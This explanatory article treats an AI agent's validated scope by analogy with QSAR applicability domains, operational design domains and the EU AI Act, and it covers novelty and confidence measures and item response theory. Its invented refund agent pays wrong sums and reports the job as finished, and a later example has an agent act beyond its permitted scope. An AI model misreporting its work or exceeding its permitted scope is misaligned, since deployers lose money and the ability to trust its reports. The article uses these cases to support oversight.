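# Detecting when an agent's task falls outside its validated scope

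## What a validated scope is, and how chemistry came to define one

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a customer database or a payment system. Companies that deploy agents usually first measure their success rate on tasks with known right outcomes. That rate holds for tasks like those in the test and for the version of the agent that was tested. An agent's *validated scope* is the set of tasks for which tests support a stated success rate. A deployed agent may also receive requests outside that scope and will normally attempt them, so the deployer needs a way to recognise them before the agent starts or while it works.

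In an invented example, a retailer tests an agent on 400 refund requests, all in English, each about a single order in a single currency. The agent settles 384 correctly, or 96%. In its second week of service, a business customer asks for refunds on forty orders, in three currencies, from two accounts that have since merged. The agent has every tool the job seems to need. It looks up the orders, converts the amounts at today's exchange rate instead of the rate on the day of purchase, pays out the wrong sums and reports the job as finished. No tool returns an error, and no rule forbids the request. The 96% is accurate for the tested requests, but it doesn't predict how the agent will handle this one, because none of the 400 tests involved a currency conversion.

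Toxicologists and drug chemists have dealt with the same problem for decades. Their models use a chemical's structure to predict what it will do, and regulators use the predictions for chemicals that no laboratory has tested. Under international principles in place since 2004, each model should come with a statement of the chemicals it is good for. Chemists call that range the model's *applicability domain*.

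### A model with one equation

A quantitative structure-activity relationship, or QSAR, is a model that predicts a chemical's property or effect from its structure. It works from measured or calculated features of the molecule, which chemists call descriptors, and it rests on the premise that similar structures behave similarly. One of the simplest predicts how poisonous a chemical is to the fathead minnow, a small fish common in toxicity testing:

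log(1/LC50) = 0.846 log Kow + 1.39

LC50 is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fish within 96 hours. Kow, the octanol-water partition coefficient, is the ratio of a chemical's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water. A log Kow of 3 means the concentration in octanol is a thousand times higher. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) coordinates chemical testing rules among industrialised countries. The toxicologist Mark Cronin examined the equation in a case study for its *Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2004). The equation's developers had fitted it to 58 chemicals that all act by *non-polar narcosis*, in which molecules build up in cell membranes. The more readily such a chemical leaves water for fat, the less of it is needed to kill the fish, so Kow alone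 is enough to predict its toxicity.

For 1-octanol, one of the 58 chemicals, log Kow is 2.97. The equation predicts an LC50 of 0.000125 moles per litre, and the measured value is 0.000105. For 20 other chemicals of the same kind, Cronin put the 95% confidence interval at ±0.64 log units, so a prediction usually falls within a factor of about four of the measured value.

Acrolein is a herbicide for clearing weeds from irrigation canals. PPDB's *Acrolein*, an entry in a pesticide database at the University of Hertfordshire, lists its log Kow as -0.01. Put into the equation, that value yields an LC50 of about 2.3 grams per litre, which would make acrolein nearly harmless to fish. Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Tier II Acute and Chronic Aquatic Life Values* (2015) gives a mean acute value for the fathead minnow of 15.13 micrograms per litre. The prediction is about 150,000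 times too high. (Published values of acrolein's log Kow disagree; with the figure of 0.90 that also circulates, the prediction would still be some 26,000 times too high.)

The failure is silent because the wrong answer has the same form as a right one. A range check would not have caught it, because the developers stated that the equation applies to chemicals with a log Kow between -1.24 and 5.13, and acrolein is well within that range. Acrolein breaks their second condition, that the chemical act by non-polar narcosis. It destroys cells by cross-linking their proteins, and the equation has no term for that. OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) also cites work in which acrolein was considerably more toxic than a relationship for the other chemicals in its family would predict.

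The retailer's agent is in a similar position. The forty-order request used the same tools and database as the tests, so a check on those two features would have passed it.

### From a workshop in Setubal to a legal condition

At the start of the 2000s, regulators had no common way of judging such models, and practice varied even between agencies in the same country. The chemical industry acted first, when two of its associations, the International Council of Chemical Associations and the European Chemical Industry Council, held a workshop in Setubal, Portugal, on 4-6 March 2002. The workshop proposed six principles, including that a QSAR should come with a definition of its domain, but gave no guidance on applying them. The OECD then set up an expert group, which tested the principles in eleven case studies of existing models and software.

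Cronin's case study covered four models of fish toxicity, and only the developers of the one-equation model above had stated a domain. For two others, Cronin later worked out a range of descriptor values from the published training data. Cronin could not do this for the fourth, a commercial program called MultiCASE, because the article describing the model listed neither the data nor the descriptors. Similarly, an outsider can reconstruct an agent's missing scope only with access to the list of tested tasks.

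The expert group reworded the six principles into five, and OECD member countries agreed on them in November 2004. Under OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model put forward for regulatory use should come with:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning a clear account of the effect it predicts and of the experiment that measures that effect;
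2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce its predictions;
3. a defined domain of applicability, covering the structures, properties and mechanisms for which its predictions are reliable;
4. appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity, that is, of performance both on the training data and on chemicals the developers did not use;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible: a reason why these descriptors should bear on this effect.

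The experts could not agree on the fourth principle. The Setubal wording had kept fit to the training data separate from predictive power on new data, and many of them wanted to restore that separation because they thought the merged version gave too little weight to tests on outside chemicals. The explanatory note to the third principle recommended further work on what information a domain requires and how to obtain it, so countries had agreed to ask for something that nobody yet had a standard way to produce.

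In 2005, Netzeva and colleagues reported a definition from a workshop of ECVAM, the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods. The 2007 OECD guidance adopted it, defining an applicability domain as the "response and chemical structure space" in which a model predicts "with a given reliability". "Chemical structure" covers the inputs and "response" the range of outcomes. The guidance gives the example of a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. If its developers know the effect of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, then pentanol lies inside the domain, since it belongs to the same series and its weight falls between two known cases. Methanol and octanol lie outside because methanol is lighter than all the known cases and octanol is heavier. But octanol is well inside the domain of the fish equation, so a chemical can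 only be called "out of domain" for a particular model.

The words "with a given reliability" mean that a domain has no single correct boundary. A wider domain provides predictions for more chemicals, but more of those predictions are poor. Under the guidance, whoever makes the regulatory decision chooses the balance. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, a 2025 review, likewise describes the domain as the limits within which a model performs accurately to varying degrees.

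By then the domain was also part of the law. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), lets QSAR results replace laboratory tests on four conditions. The model's scientific validity must be established, the substance must fall within the applicability domain, the results must be adequate for classification or risk assessment, and the documentation must be adequate and reliable. The domain condition applies to each substance separately, so even a valid model's results can't replace tests for a substance outside its domain. A 2023 OECD assessment framework and the UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026) both keep this condition.

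The definition of a validated scope is adapted from the one in chemistry, with tasks in place of chemicals and a success rate in place of predictive reliability. The adaptation is imperfect in at least one respect, because chemists broadly agree on how to write down a molecule, but tasks have no comparable notation.

### Validated scope, permitted scope and competence

Deployers can easily confuse the validated scope with two other sets of tasks. The *permitted scope* is the set of tasks the deployer allows the agent to do, tested or not. *Competence* is the set of tasks the agent would do correctly, even if they are untested or not allowed. People can write down the permitted scope and work out the validated scope from test records, but they can only estimate competence.

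The refund agent can illustrate every way the three can differ. In this example, the tests included orders of all sizes, and the retailer has since limited the agent to refunds of up to €1,000 in total.

| Request | In validated scope? | Permitted? | Would the agent succeed? | What could flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 refund, one order; the receipt shows two dates and the agent picks the wrong one | Yes | Yes | No | A confidence measure, if the agent wavers |
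| €900 refund across forty orders and three currencies | No | Yes | No | A novelty measure; a confidence measure, if the agent wavers |
| €80 refund, one order, request in Portuguese | No | Yes | Yes | A novelty measure |
| €3,000 refund, one order | Yes | No | Yes | A check against the written limit |
| €3,000 refund, one order, with the two-date receipt | Yes | No | No | A check against the written limit; perhaps a confidence measure |
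| Closing a customer's account | No | No | Yes | A check against the written limits; a novelty measure |

The first row is compatible with the tests, which found a 96% success rate, or four failures in a hundred. In chemistry, the 2007 OECD guidance similarly warns that a prediction can be unreliable for a chemical inside the domain and reliable for one outside it. When a task falls outside the validated scope, the tests therefore no longer provide evidence that the agent will succeed, but it still might. As the Portuguese request shows, a deployer who stops every untested task will stop some that would have gone well.

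Rows two and three concern the gap between what the tests cover and what the deployer allows. Regulators face a similar gap when a model is highly accurate on a narrow class of chemicals that rarely occurs among the substances they must assess. The guidance calls the value of such a model questionable and describes comparing its domain with the official inventory before relying on it. A deployer can likewise compare an agent's tested tasks with the requests it expects to allow, which can reveal a large gap before any customer uses the agent.

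A check against written limits detects only requests that exceed the permitted scope. It passes the forty-order refund because €900 is under the limit. Detecting that this request is outside the validated scope requires a signal about the task or the agent.

### Novelty measures and confidence measures

Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, point out that a test result gives the average error rate but cannot give the chance of error for a particular molecule. That chance may be well above average if the molecule is unlike anything in the training data, or if it lies close to the model's decision boundary, where the classes overlap and small differences separate, say, toxic molecules from harmless ones. Detecting each situation requires a different kind of signal.

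A *novelty measure* scores how different a new case is from the tested cases. It uses only the features of the case, not the model's answer, so it can be computed before the agent acts. For the refund agent, these features might be the number of orders and the number of currencies. A request with forty orders and three currencies would then score as highly novel if every test had one order and one currency. The score misses differences in any feature that wasn't chosen for it, so a measure based on log Kow alone would rate acrolein as completely familiar. Machine-learning researchers call the task of flagging inputs unlike a model's training or test data *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*.

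A *confidence measure* scores how sure a model or group of models is that its answer is right or that it will succeed. For example, a random forest is a collection of decision trees that each vote on the answer. If 490 of 500 trees vote "toxic", the molecule is far from the boundary; if 260 do, it is close. With an agent, one can run the planning step several times and check whether the plans agree, or ask the agent to estimate its chance of success. A confidence measure can detect the problem with the two-date receipt, which no novelty measure would detect. However, it misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the refund agent wrongly uses today's exchange rate in every run, its plans will agree even though they are all wrong.

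Klingspohn and colleagues report that an earlier comparison of many measures, on a single data set, found novelty measures weaker than confidence measures. Their own criterion is how well a measure ranks predictions from most to least reliable, which concerns the model's competence. Confidence measures have an advantage by this criterion because they draw on the model that makes the errors. But a deployer cannot tell from a high confidence score whether the tests cover a request.

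Confidence is also less useful when the system optimizes for it. *PROFIS*, a 2025 paper on designing candidate drug molecules, uses a search for the molecules the classifier is most confident about. Nearly everything the search returns will therefore have high confidence, so the paper defines the applicability domain by distance from the training molecules instead.

Either kind of score still needs a cut-off. *Conformal prediction* turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate, provided that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Beyond Heuristics*, a 2026 paper, applied it to QSAR classifiers and met its 90% target on every data set.

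### AUROC, false alarms and calibration

Suppose a detector scores each request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for requests it places further outside the validated scope. Three requests that are actually out of scope score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four that are in scope score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the positives are the out-of-scope requests. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs. The positive scores higher in eleven of them, and in the other it scores 0.4 against the negative's 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Klingspohn and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure, but they count wrong predictions as the positives. The same detector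 can have a high AUROC for finding out-of-scope tasks and a low one for finding failures, so readers need to know what counted as positive to interpret a reported AUROC.

AUROC measures how well the detector ranks tasks, independent of any cut-off. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of in-scope tasks that the detector wrongly flags, depends on the cut-off the deployer chooses. With a cut-off of 0.35, the detector catches all three out-of-scope requests but also flags one of the four in-scope ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%. With a cut-off of 0.65, it flags no in-scope requests but misses one out-of-scope request. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most requests are in scope. If 20 requests in 1,000 are out of scope, a detector that catches 18 of them with a false-alarm rate of 5% will also flag 49 of the 980 others, so only about one in four flagged requests will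 be out of scope.

*Calibration* applies to scores that claim to be probabilities. An agent's forecasts are calibrated if, among the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success, about 80 in 100 succeed. If only 55 do, the agent is overconfident. Good calibration and good ranking are separate properties. An agent that succeeds on 96% of its tasks and forecasts 96% for each of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical forecasts can't rank the tasks. An agent that forecasts 99% for every task it will complete and 98% for every task it will fail ranks them perfectly, but its forecasts are useless as probabilities.

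A forecaster's calibration also depends on the tasks. If a deployer finds that 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time on refunds for single orders, they don't yet know whether the same holds for refunds on forty orders in three currencies.

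## Writing the scope down so that a request can be checked

By the early 2020s, regulators had learned from experience that a QSAR model can satisfy all five OECD principles and still give a prediction they cannot accept. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a separate check for each prediction. An assessor first decides whether the model is valid, then whether the prediction is acceptable for the specific chemical and decision. A deployer can likewise test an agent and then check each request against a written record of the tests.

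### A separate check for each prediction

The framework sets four principles for a prediction:

1. the inputs to the model are correct;
2. the substance falls within the model's applicability domain;
3. the prediction is reliable;
4. the outcome is fit for the regulatory purpose.

A prediction can pass the checks on inputs and domain and still be useless for the decision. In the OECD's example, the decision depends on whether a substance's water solubility is above or below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and the model predicts 0.09 with uncertainty too high to tell which.

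The framework assesses domain and reliability separately. Developers define the domain in advance for all chemicals, while the assessor judges reliability for one chemical at a time, using evidence such as the model's accuracy on similar chemicals and its agreement with other models. A prediction for a chemical inside the domain is less reliable if the training set has few examples like it. A chemical can also be outside the domain only because nobody had measured anything like it when the developers built the model. If later measurements on similar chemicals agree with the model, its prediction for that chemical becomes more reliable, even though the written domain hasn't changed. The OECD expects the reliability assessment to be the hardest part of the work and to need expert judgment. A domain check takes less work, and many programs now run one automatically with every prediction.

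The domain check has three outcomes. If the substance is inside the domain, the assessor goes on to assess reliability. If it is clearly outside, or one of the developers' stated exclusions applies, the assessor should drop the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as a laboratory test being technically impossible. Borderline cases, which the OECD calls intermediate, include chemicals near the boundary and chemicals that the definition doesn't clearly place on either side. For these, the decision depends on the reliability assessment.

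The reporting forms follow the same division. A model's developer completes a QSAR Model Reporting Format (QMRF), and whoever applies the model to a particular chemical completes a QSAR Prediction Reporting Format (QPRF). In the second edition of the framework (2024), the OECD added a form for results that combine several predictions. The assessor assigns high uncertainty by default to any undocumented point, which counts against the prediction.

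*ACD/Ames Mutagenicity* (Kovarich, Lanevskij and Sazonovas, 2018) is a completed copy of the model form for a commercial program that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations in Salmonella bacteria. The program gives each prediction a reliability index from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying the chemical's similarity to its closest relatives in the training set by a measure of how consistently the model fits those relatives. A prediction below 0.3 is outside the domain, one from 0.3 to 0.5 is borderline, and higher values indicate moderate or high reliability. A chemical with a similarity of 0.8 and a consistency of 0.3 scores 0.24, so it is outside the domain even though the training set contains close relatives. Anyone with the software can place a new chemical in one of these bands without asking the developers. A scope statement for an agent should likewise let anyone who has it check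 whether a new request is in scope.

### The five principles applied to an agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices of up to €5,000 in one ledger system, the software that holds its accounts. In the company's tests, the agent did 460 of 500 tasks correctly (92%). Each of the five OECD principles for models corresponds to something the company should write down about this agent, although none transfers perfectly.

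The defined endpoint becomes a success criterion. Here, success might mean that the right supplier receives the right amount exactly once and that the ledger shows the payment under the right account. Without such a definition, two testers could report different success rates from the same 500 results, because one might accept a payment that reached the supplier but was recorded under the wrong account. The idea transfers poorly to tasks with no agreed right outcome. The Salmonella model predicts the result of a laboratory test that has a published OECD protocol, but no such protocol exists for deciding whether someone negotiated a contract well.

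The company has to identify the whole system it tested, rather than an unambiguous algorithm. That system includes the model version, the prompt, the tools, and the scaffold that connects the model to them. The company doesn't necessarily need to know how the model works inside. For some purposes, the OECD lets assessors accept a program whose algorithm the developer has not fully disclosed, if they can run it and reproduce its predictions. But an agent's results are harder to reproduce than those of a QSAR model like the fish equation, which gives the same answer every time. An agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task, and the provider may change or withdraw the model. Version changes cause problems in chemistry too. Kovarich and colleagues disclose that the accuracy figures on their form are for the original model, while the current software also draws on a much larger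 library of molecules. For agents, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a machine-verifiable certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test evidence.

For an agent, the applicability domain becomes a description of the tested tasks, covering their type, data, length, stakes and users. The chemical definition also includes the range of outcomes, which a deployer can easily forget. Suppose the right outcome was to pay in 488 of the 500 tests and to reject a duplicate invoice in the other 12. The company then has plenty of evidence about how the agent makes payments but very little about how it rejects invoices.

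Task type is the hardest part of the mapping to make precise, because it depends on who is sorting the tasks. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives the example of household agents, where one study might fall under object manipulation and another under navigation. Two testers with different categories could therefore disagree about whether a new household task is of a tested type. Stakes are a separate problem, because a €4,000 invoice may be no harder to pay than a €40 one, but the same mistake costs a hundred times as much. The amount mainly affects what the company should permit and what error rate it can tolerate, which chemists would consider under fitness for purpose.

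The company reports performance as the agent's success rate inside the domain. The OECD wants developers to measure performance within the domain they have defined, and Kovarich and colleagues did so. They left out the 245 of 1,577 test chemicals that scored below 0.3 and reported 84.6% accuracy on the remaining 1,332. The OECD also says that developers can generally get better performance by narrowing the domain. Suppose the agent correctly handled 380 of the company's 400 test invoices with ten lines or fewer (95%), but only 80 of the 100 longer ones (80%). If the company limits the scope to short invoices, it can report a success rate of 95% instead of 92%, but a fifth of the invoices will be out of scope.

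The company should choose that boundary before it sees the results. If it draws the boundary after finding the failures, so as to exclude them, the 95% will be too high, and it will need fresh invoices to measure the real rate. The OECD similarly warns about developers who let information from the test set influence the model. With agents, a general model may also have seen public benchmark tasks during training. A company that tests on its own private invoices avoids most of that problem.

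The mechanistic interpretation becomes a reason why success should carry over to untested tasks. For the invoice agent, the reason might be that the work is the same for every supplier: read the invoice, match it to the purchase order, and pay. If so, the agent should do just as well with new suppliers, which the company can check by holding some suppliers back from the tests. This is still the weakest of the five transfers, because the company's reason describes the task, and the company can't be sure that the model does the task that way. Chemists, by contrast, have evidence from outside the fish equation that narcotic chemicals build up in cell membranes.

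### Operational design domains and intended purpose

Engineers of self-driving vehicles already write something close to a scope statement. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions they designed an automated driving system for, such as particular roads, areas, weather and times of day. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, as first adopted, the manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries, and the system must recognise conditions including rain, fog, light and road markings. The system must also anticipate leaving its ODD. When it reaches the boundary, it must stop the vehicle safely and warn any operator.

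Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The draft, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe the geography, roads, environment and traffic of the system's operational design domain (ODD). They would also have to present a structured argument, with evidence, that they had validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. An ODD alone records what engineers designed the system for, but with that evidence added, it comes close to a validated scope.

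Vehicles have two advantages over agents here. Sensors can measure rain or darkness continuously, but no instrument measures whether a request for payment has turned into a negotiation. A vehicle can also usually stop somewhere safe, while an agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments may leave the accounts in a mess. For both, nobody can list every situation in advance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this point about driving and concludes that the tests must at least cover all the essential scenarios in the design.

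The UN negotiators also discussed what should happen when a vehicle moves to a new area. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove brackets from the ODD paragraph in section 7.3.1.3* summarises text under which an area within the existing bounds might require no change to the ODD, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. An area with different traffic laws would require an amendment to the safety case. For the invoice agent, a new supplier with ordinary invoices is like an area within the existing bounds, and a supplier from a country with different tax rules is like an area with different traffic laws.

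In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending ODDs to general AI models. Khlaaf argues that a general model has so many possible uses that nobody can evaluate its risks until someone defines the conditions of use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf's categories, which include the application, the users and the assets at risk, are meant for finding hazards and are too coarse for checking single requests, since "finance" would cover both paying an invoice and renegotiating a contract. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* comes closer to allowing such checks with an "operational envelope" that lists an agent's authorised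 actions and subject areas, along with safety and regulatory constraints. However, the list of authorised actions describes what the agent is permitted to do, and a company could write it without testing the agent.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses would count as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the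 guidelines also treat several AI systems as one when their outputs feed into the same decision.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. The guidelines still give providers a reason to describe limits clearly. But a provider could intend an agent for "all finance work" after testing it only on invoices, so a deployer can't infer the validated scope from the intended purpose.

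### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information, as of 31 December 2025, on 30 widely used general-purpose agents. The researchers found capability benchmark results for nine of the agents, no internal safety results for 25, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) covering the agent itself as well as the underlying model. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and four companies sent substantive comments.

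These numbers measure what the developers published, and the developers may have tested far more. The numbers also cover safety and general capability, while a deployer needs to know which tasks were tested.

Better disclosure would help only partly, because the platform's developer and its customer often both shape the final agent. Staufer and colleagues describe platforms such as HubSpot's, where business customers configure their own agents. The developer can't foresee every use, and customers have no way to inspect the model. The company that connects an agent to its own ledger is therefore best placed to test the combination, and it should write the scope statement. Someone must also apply that statement once the agent is in use. FINOS's *Model overreach and scope creep beyond validated use*, an entry in a financial-industry foundation's list of threats, describes how agents drift out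 of their validated scope when users discover new applications or a company repurposes the system without evaluating it again.

### When the agent can do more than the tests cover

This may seem too cautious for a general-purpose model. Unlike a QSAR developer, who knows the training set and can draw the domain around it, the deployer of an agent usually doesn't know what the model's training data contained, and often sees it succeed at tasks far from any test. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture was a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Nobody knew the answer, so no test with known answers could have included it, and any scope built from tested tasks would have excluded it.

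The objection is correct that the agent's competence may extend well beyond what the evidence covers. But the unknown training data are a reason to build the scope from tested tasks, because the deployer knows both what the agent had to do in them and whether it succeeded. Impressive successes can't replace these tests. A proof shows that a model could solve one problem, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many comparable problems it tried and failed to solve.

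Mathematicians also have less need for a success rate. OpenAI released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step, so people could verify the result without relying on the model's record. The invoice agent's payments have no such check. If it sends money to the wrong account, the company may find out only when the supplier complains.

General ability is a good reason to run more tests. A manager who knows how well current models handle currencies could reasonably expect the invoice agent to get many foreign invoices right. If the agent then does well in tests on a good sample of foreign-currency invoices, its validated scope grows without any change to the agent, much as new measurements can make a QSAR prediction more reliable without any change to the model.

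### A scope statement for the invoice agent

The company's statement could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The right supplier receives the right amount once, and the ledger shows it under the right account; the agent rejects duplicates |
| System | One dated model version, one prompt, one scaffold release; tools to read invoices, search the ledger and make payments |
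| Task type | Settle one invoice against one purchase order |
| Data | Invoices in euros; supplier already in the ledger; bank details on the invoice match the ledger |
| Length | 1 to 40 invoice lines |
| Stakes | Up to €5,000 per invoice |
| Users | Accounts staff |
| Performance | 460 of 500 correct (92%), on a random sample of the past year's invoices that fit this description |
| Performance by length (split chosen before the tests) | Up to 10 lines: 380 of 400 (95%); more than 10 lines: 80 of 100 (80%) |
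| Reason for success to carry over | The same steps apply to every supplier |
| Known gaps | No credit notes, foreign currencies or conflicting bank details; only 12 duplicates |
| Permitted scope | Any supplier invoice or credit note up to €5,000, or the equivalent, in this ledger |

With 460 successes in 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 89% to 94%. This interval accounts only for random sampling variation among invoices like those tested.

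Suppose the agent receives four requests. One is a six-line invoice for €1,240 of office supplies, from a supplier whose purchase order and bank details are in the ledger. This request fits every entry in the statement, so the company can rely on the tested success rate.

Another supplier sends a credit note for 900 Swiss francs. A credit note reduces what the company owes, so an agent that mistakes it for an invoice will pay out 900 francs that it should have deducted. The permitted scope includes this request, but the tests contained neither credit notes nor foreign currencies.

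A department head asks the agent to renegotiate a two-year cleaning contract. The request is outside both the validated and the permitted scope, and the company hasn't defined what success would mean. The agent may well write a persuasive email to the cleaning firm anyway.

The remaining request looks as routine as the office supplies invoice. It is a €2,300 invoice with eight lines from a known supplier. When the agent opens the supplier's record, it finds that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the ledger. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may be trying to redirect the payment. The bank details matched in all 500 tests, so this invoice is out of scope, but a check that uses only the request can't detect that before the agent starts work.

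## Choosing the features that describe a task

The company must choose *features*, the measured properties that describe each task, before it can judge how far a task is from those it tested. The credit note for 900 Swiss francs is close to the invoice agent's tested invoices in wording, with the same letterhead, supplier and product names, but its accounting is different. An ordinary invoice written in Finnish would be far from them in wording but close in accounting.

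### How chemists describe a molecule

The 2007 OECD guidance groups the features of a chemical under five headings, which overlap:

- physicochemical values, such as molecular weight or log Kow;
- structural fragments, the groups of atoms that make up the molecule;
- mechanism, the way the chemical causes its effect;
- metabolism, or what a living thing turns the chemical into;
- response, the range of outcomes in the training data.

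A chemical can be inside the domain by one of these descriptions and outside it by another. Esters act on fish by narcosis, as do hydrocarbon chains with a halogen atom such as chlorine attached. But if the halogen sits right next to the ester's carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen), the molecule reacts with large molecules in the fish and is far more toxic. A check on fragments will pass this molecule if the training set contains both esters and halogenated chains. Only a feature that records where the parts sit, or how the molecule reacts, will show that it is outside the domain.

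Two of the dihydroxybenzenes are more toxic than many models predict from their structure, because organisms metabolize them into more reactive substances. According to the guidance, such chemicals are usually the hardest to identify in advance.

The right features also depend on the effect being predicted. Phenols and anilines belong to different chemical families, but both cause the same kind of narcosis in fish, so one model of fish toxicity can cover both. A model of mutations should separate them, because aromatic amines, which include anilines, can cause mutations and phenols do not. Even when all the features are molecular fragments, two molecules may score 0.8 for similarity with one list of fragments and much lower with another.

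Chemists often combine several descriptions of a chemical. In *Tools for Prediction of Environmental Properties of Chemicals by QSAR/QSPR within REACH*, Sahigara (2013) requires a chemical to fit both the structures and the responses in the training set, and warns that a model trained only on aromatic molecules (those with rings like benzene's) may fail on molecules without such rings. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, a 2025 study of skin toxicity, uses one method to check the domain for calculated descriptors and another for fragments. The OECD guidance describes a stricter procedure with four checks in sequence: physicochemical ranges, structural similarity to chemicals that the model predicted correctly, mechanism, and metabolism.

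### Options for an agent's task

The easiest option is a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter, but the numbers mostly reflect the text's topic.

Structural counts, such as the number of documents, tools or steps, are easy to check and explain, but the number of steps is often unknown until the agent finishes. Counts can matter even when each step is easy. If the agent gets each invoice line right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get every line right on 90% of ten-line invoices but only 67% of forty-line ones.

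A *rubric* is a written rating scale, which a language model uses to rate the task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of particular subjects, each running from 0 to 5 or more. They also rated models on the same scales, so that a model's abilities can be compared with a task's demands. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

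The remaining option is to reduce the task to a single number, its estimated difficulty.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed *item response theory* to compare people who had answered different exam questions. Applied to agents, it gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. The simplest version calculates the chance of success as

P(success) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

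where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when x is 0. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance. To find the numbers, researchers take a table of which agents succeeded at which tasks and look for the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. Only the gap between the two affects the result, so they can set the average ability to 0.

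*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) estimates a difficulty of 2.58 for one task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in Python software. An agent's predicted chance of solving the task is sigmoid(ability − difficulty). That is sigmoid(0 − 2.58), or about 7%, for an agent of average ability, and sigmoid(3 − 2.58), or about 60%, for an agent with an ability of 3.

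Giving each task a single difficulty score implies that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. That is a strong assumption, since a Finnish invoice might be easy for one model and hard for another. A new task also has no difficulty estimate, because no agent has attempted it. Researchers therefore estimate the difficulty of old tasks from agents' results, then train a second model to predict difficulty from the tasks' features. The accuracy of those predictions tests how well the features capture difficulty.

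### Predicting success on coding tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran this test on four coding benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics* (2026). In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents must resolve reported software issues. In GSO they must make programs run faster, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 they must work at the command line.

The researchers compared embeddings with 15 rubric features. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 12 of these, including how much specialist knowledge the task needs, how unusual it is, how hard a solution would be to verify, and how likely a fix is to cause side effects. For the other three, a separate agent running on GPT-5.4 explored the software before rating properties such as how widely the necessary changes were spread. The researchers then used a linear formula to predict difficulty from the features.

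The table shows AUROC for tasks held out from training, with successful attempts as the positives.

| Information about the task | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each agent's average success rate) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding of the description and solution | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| 15 rubric features | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
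| Embedding and rubric features | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Rubric features from the description only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
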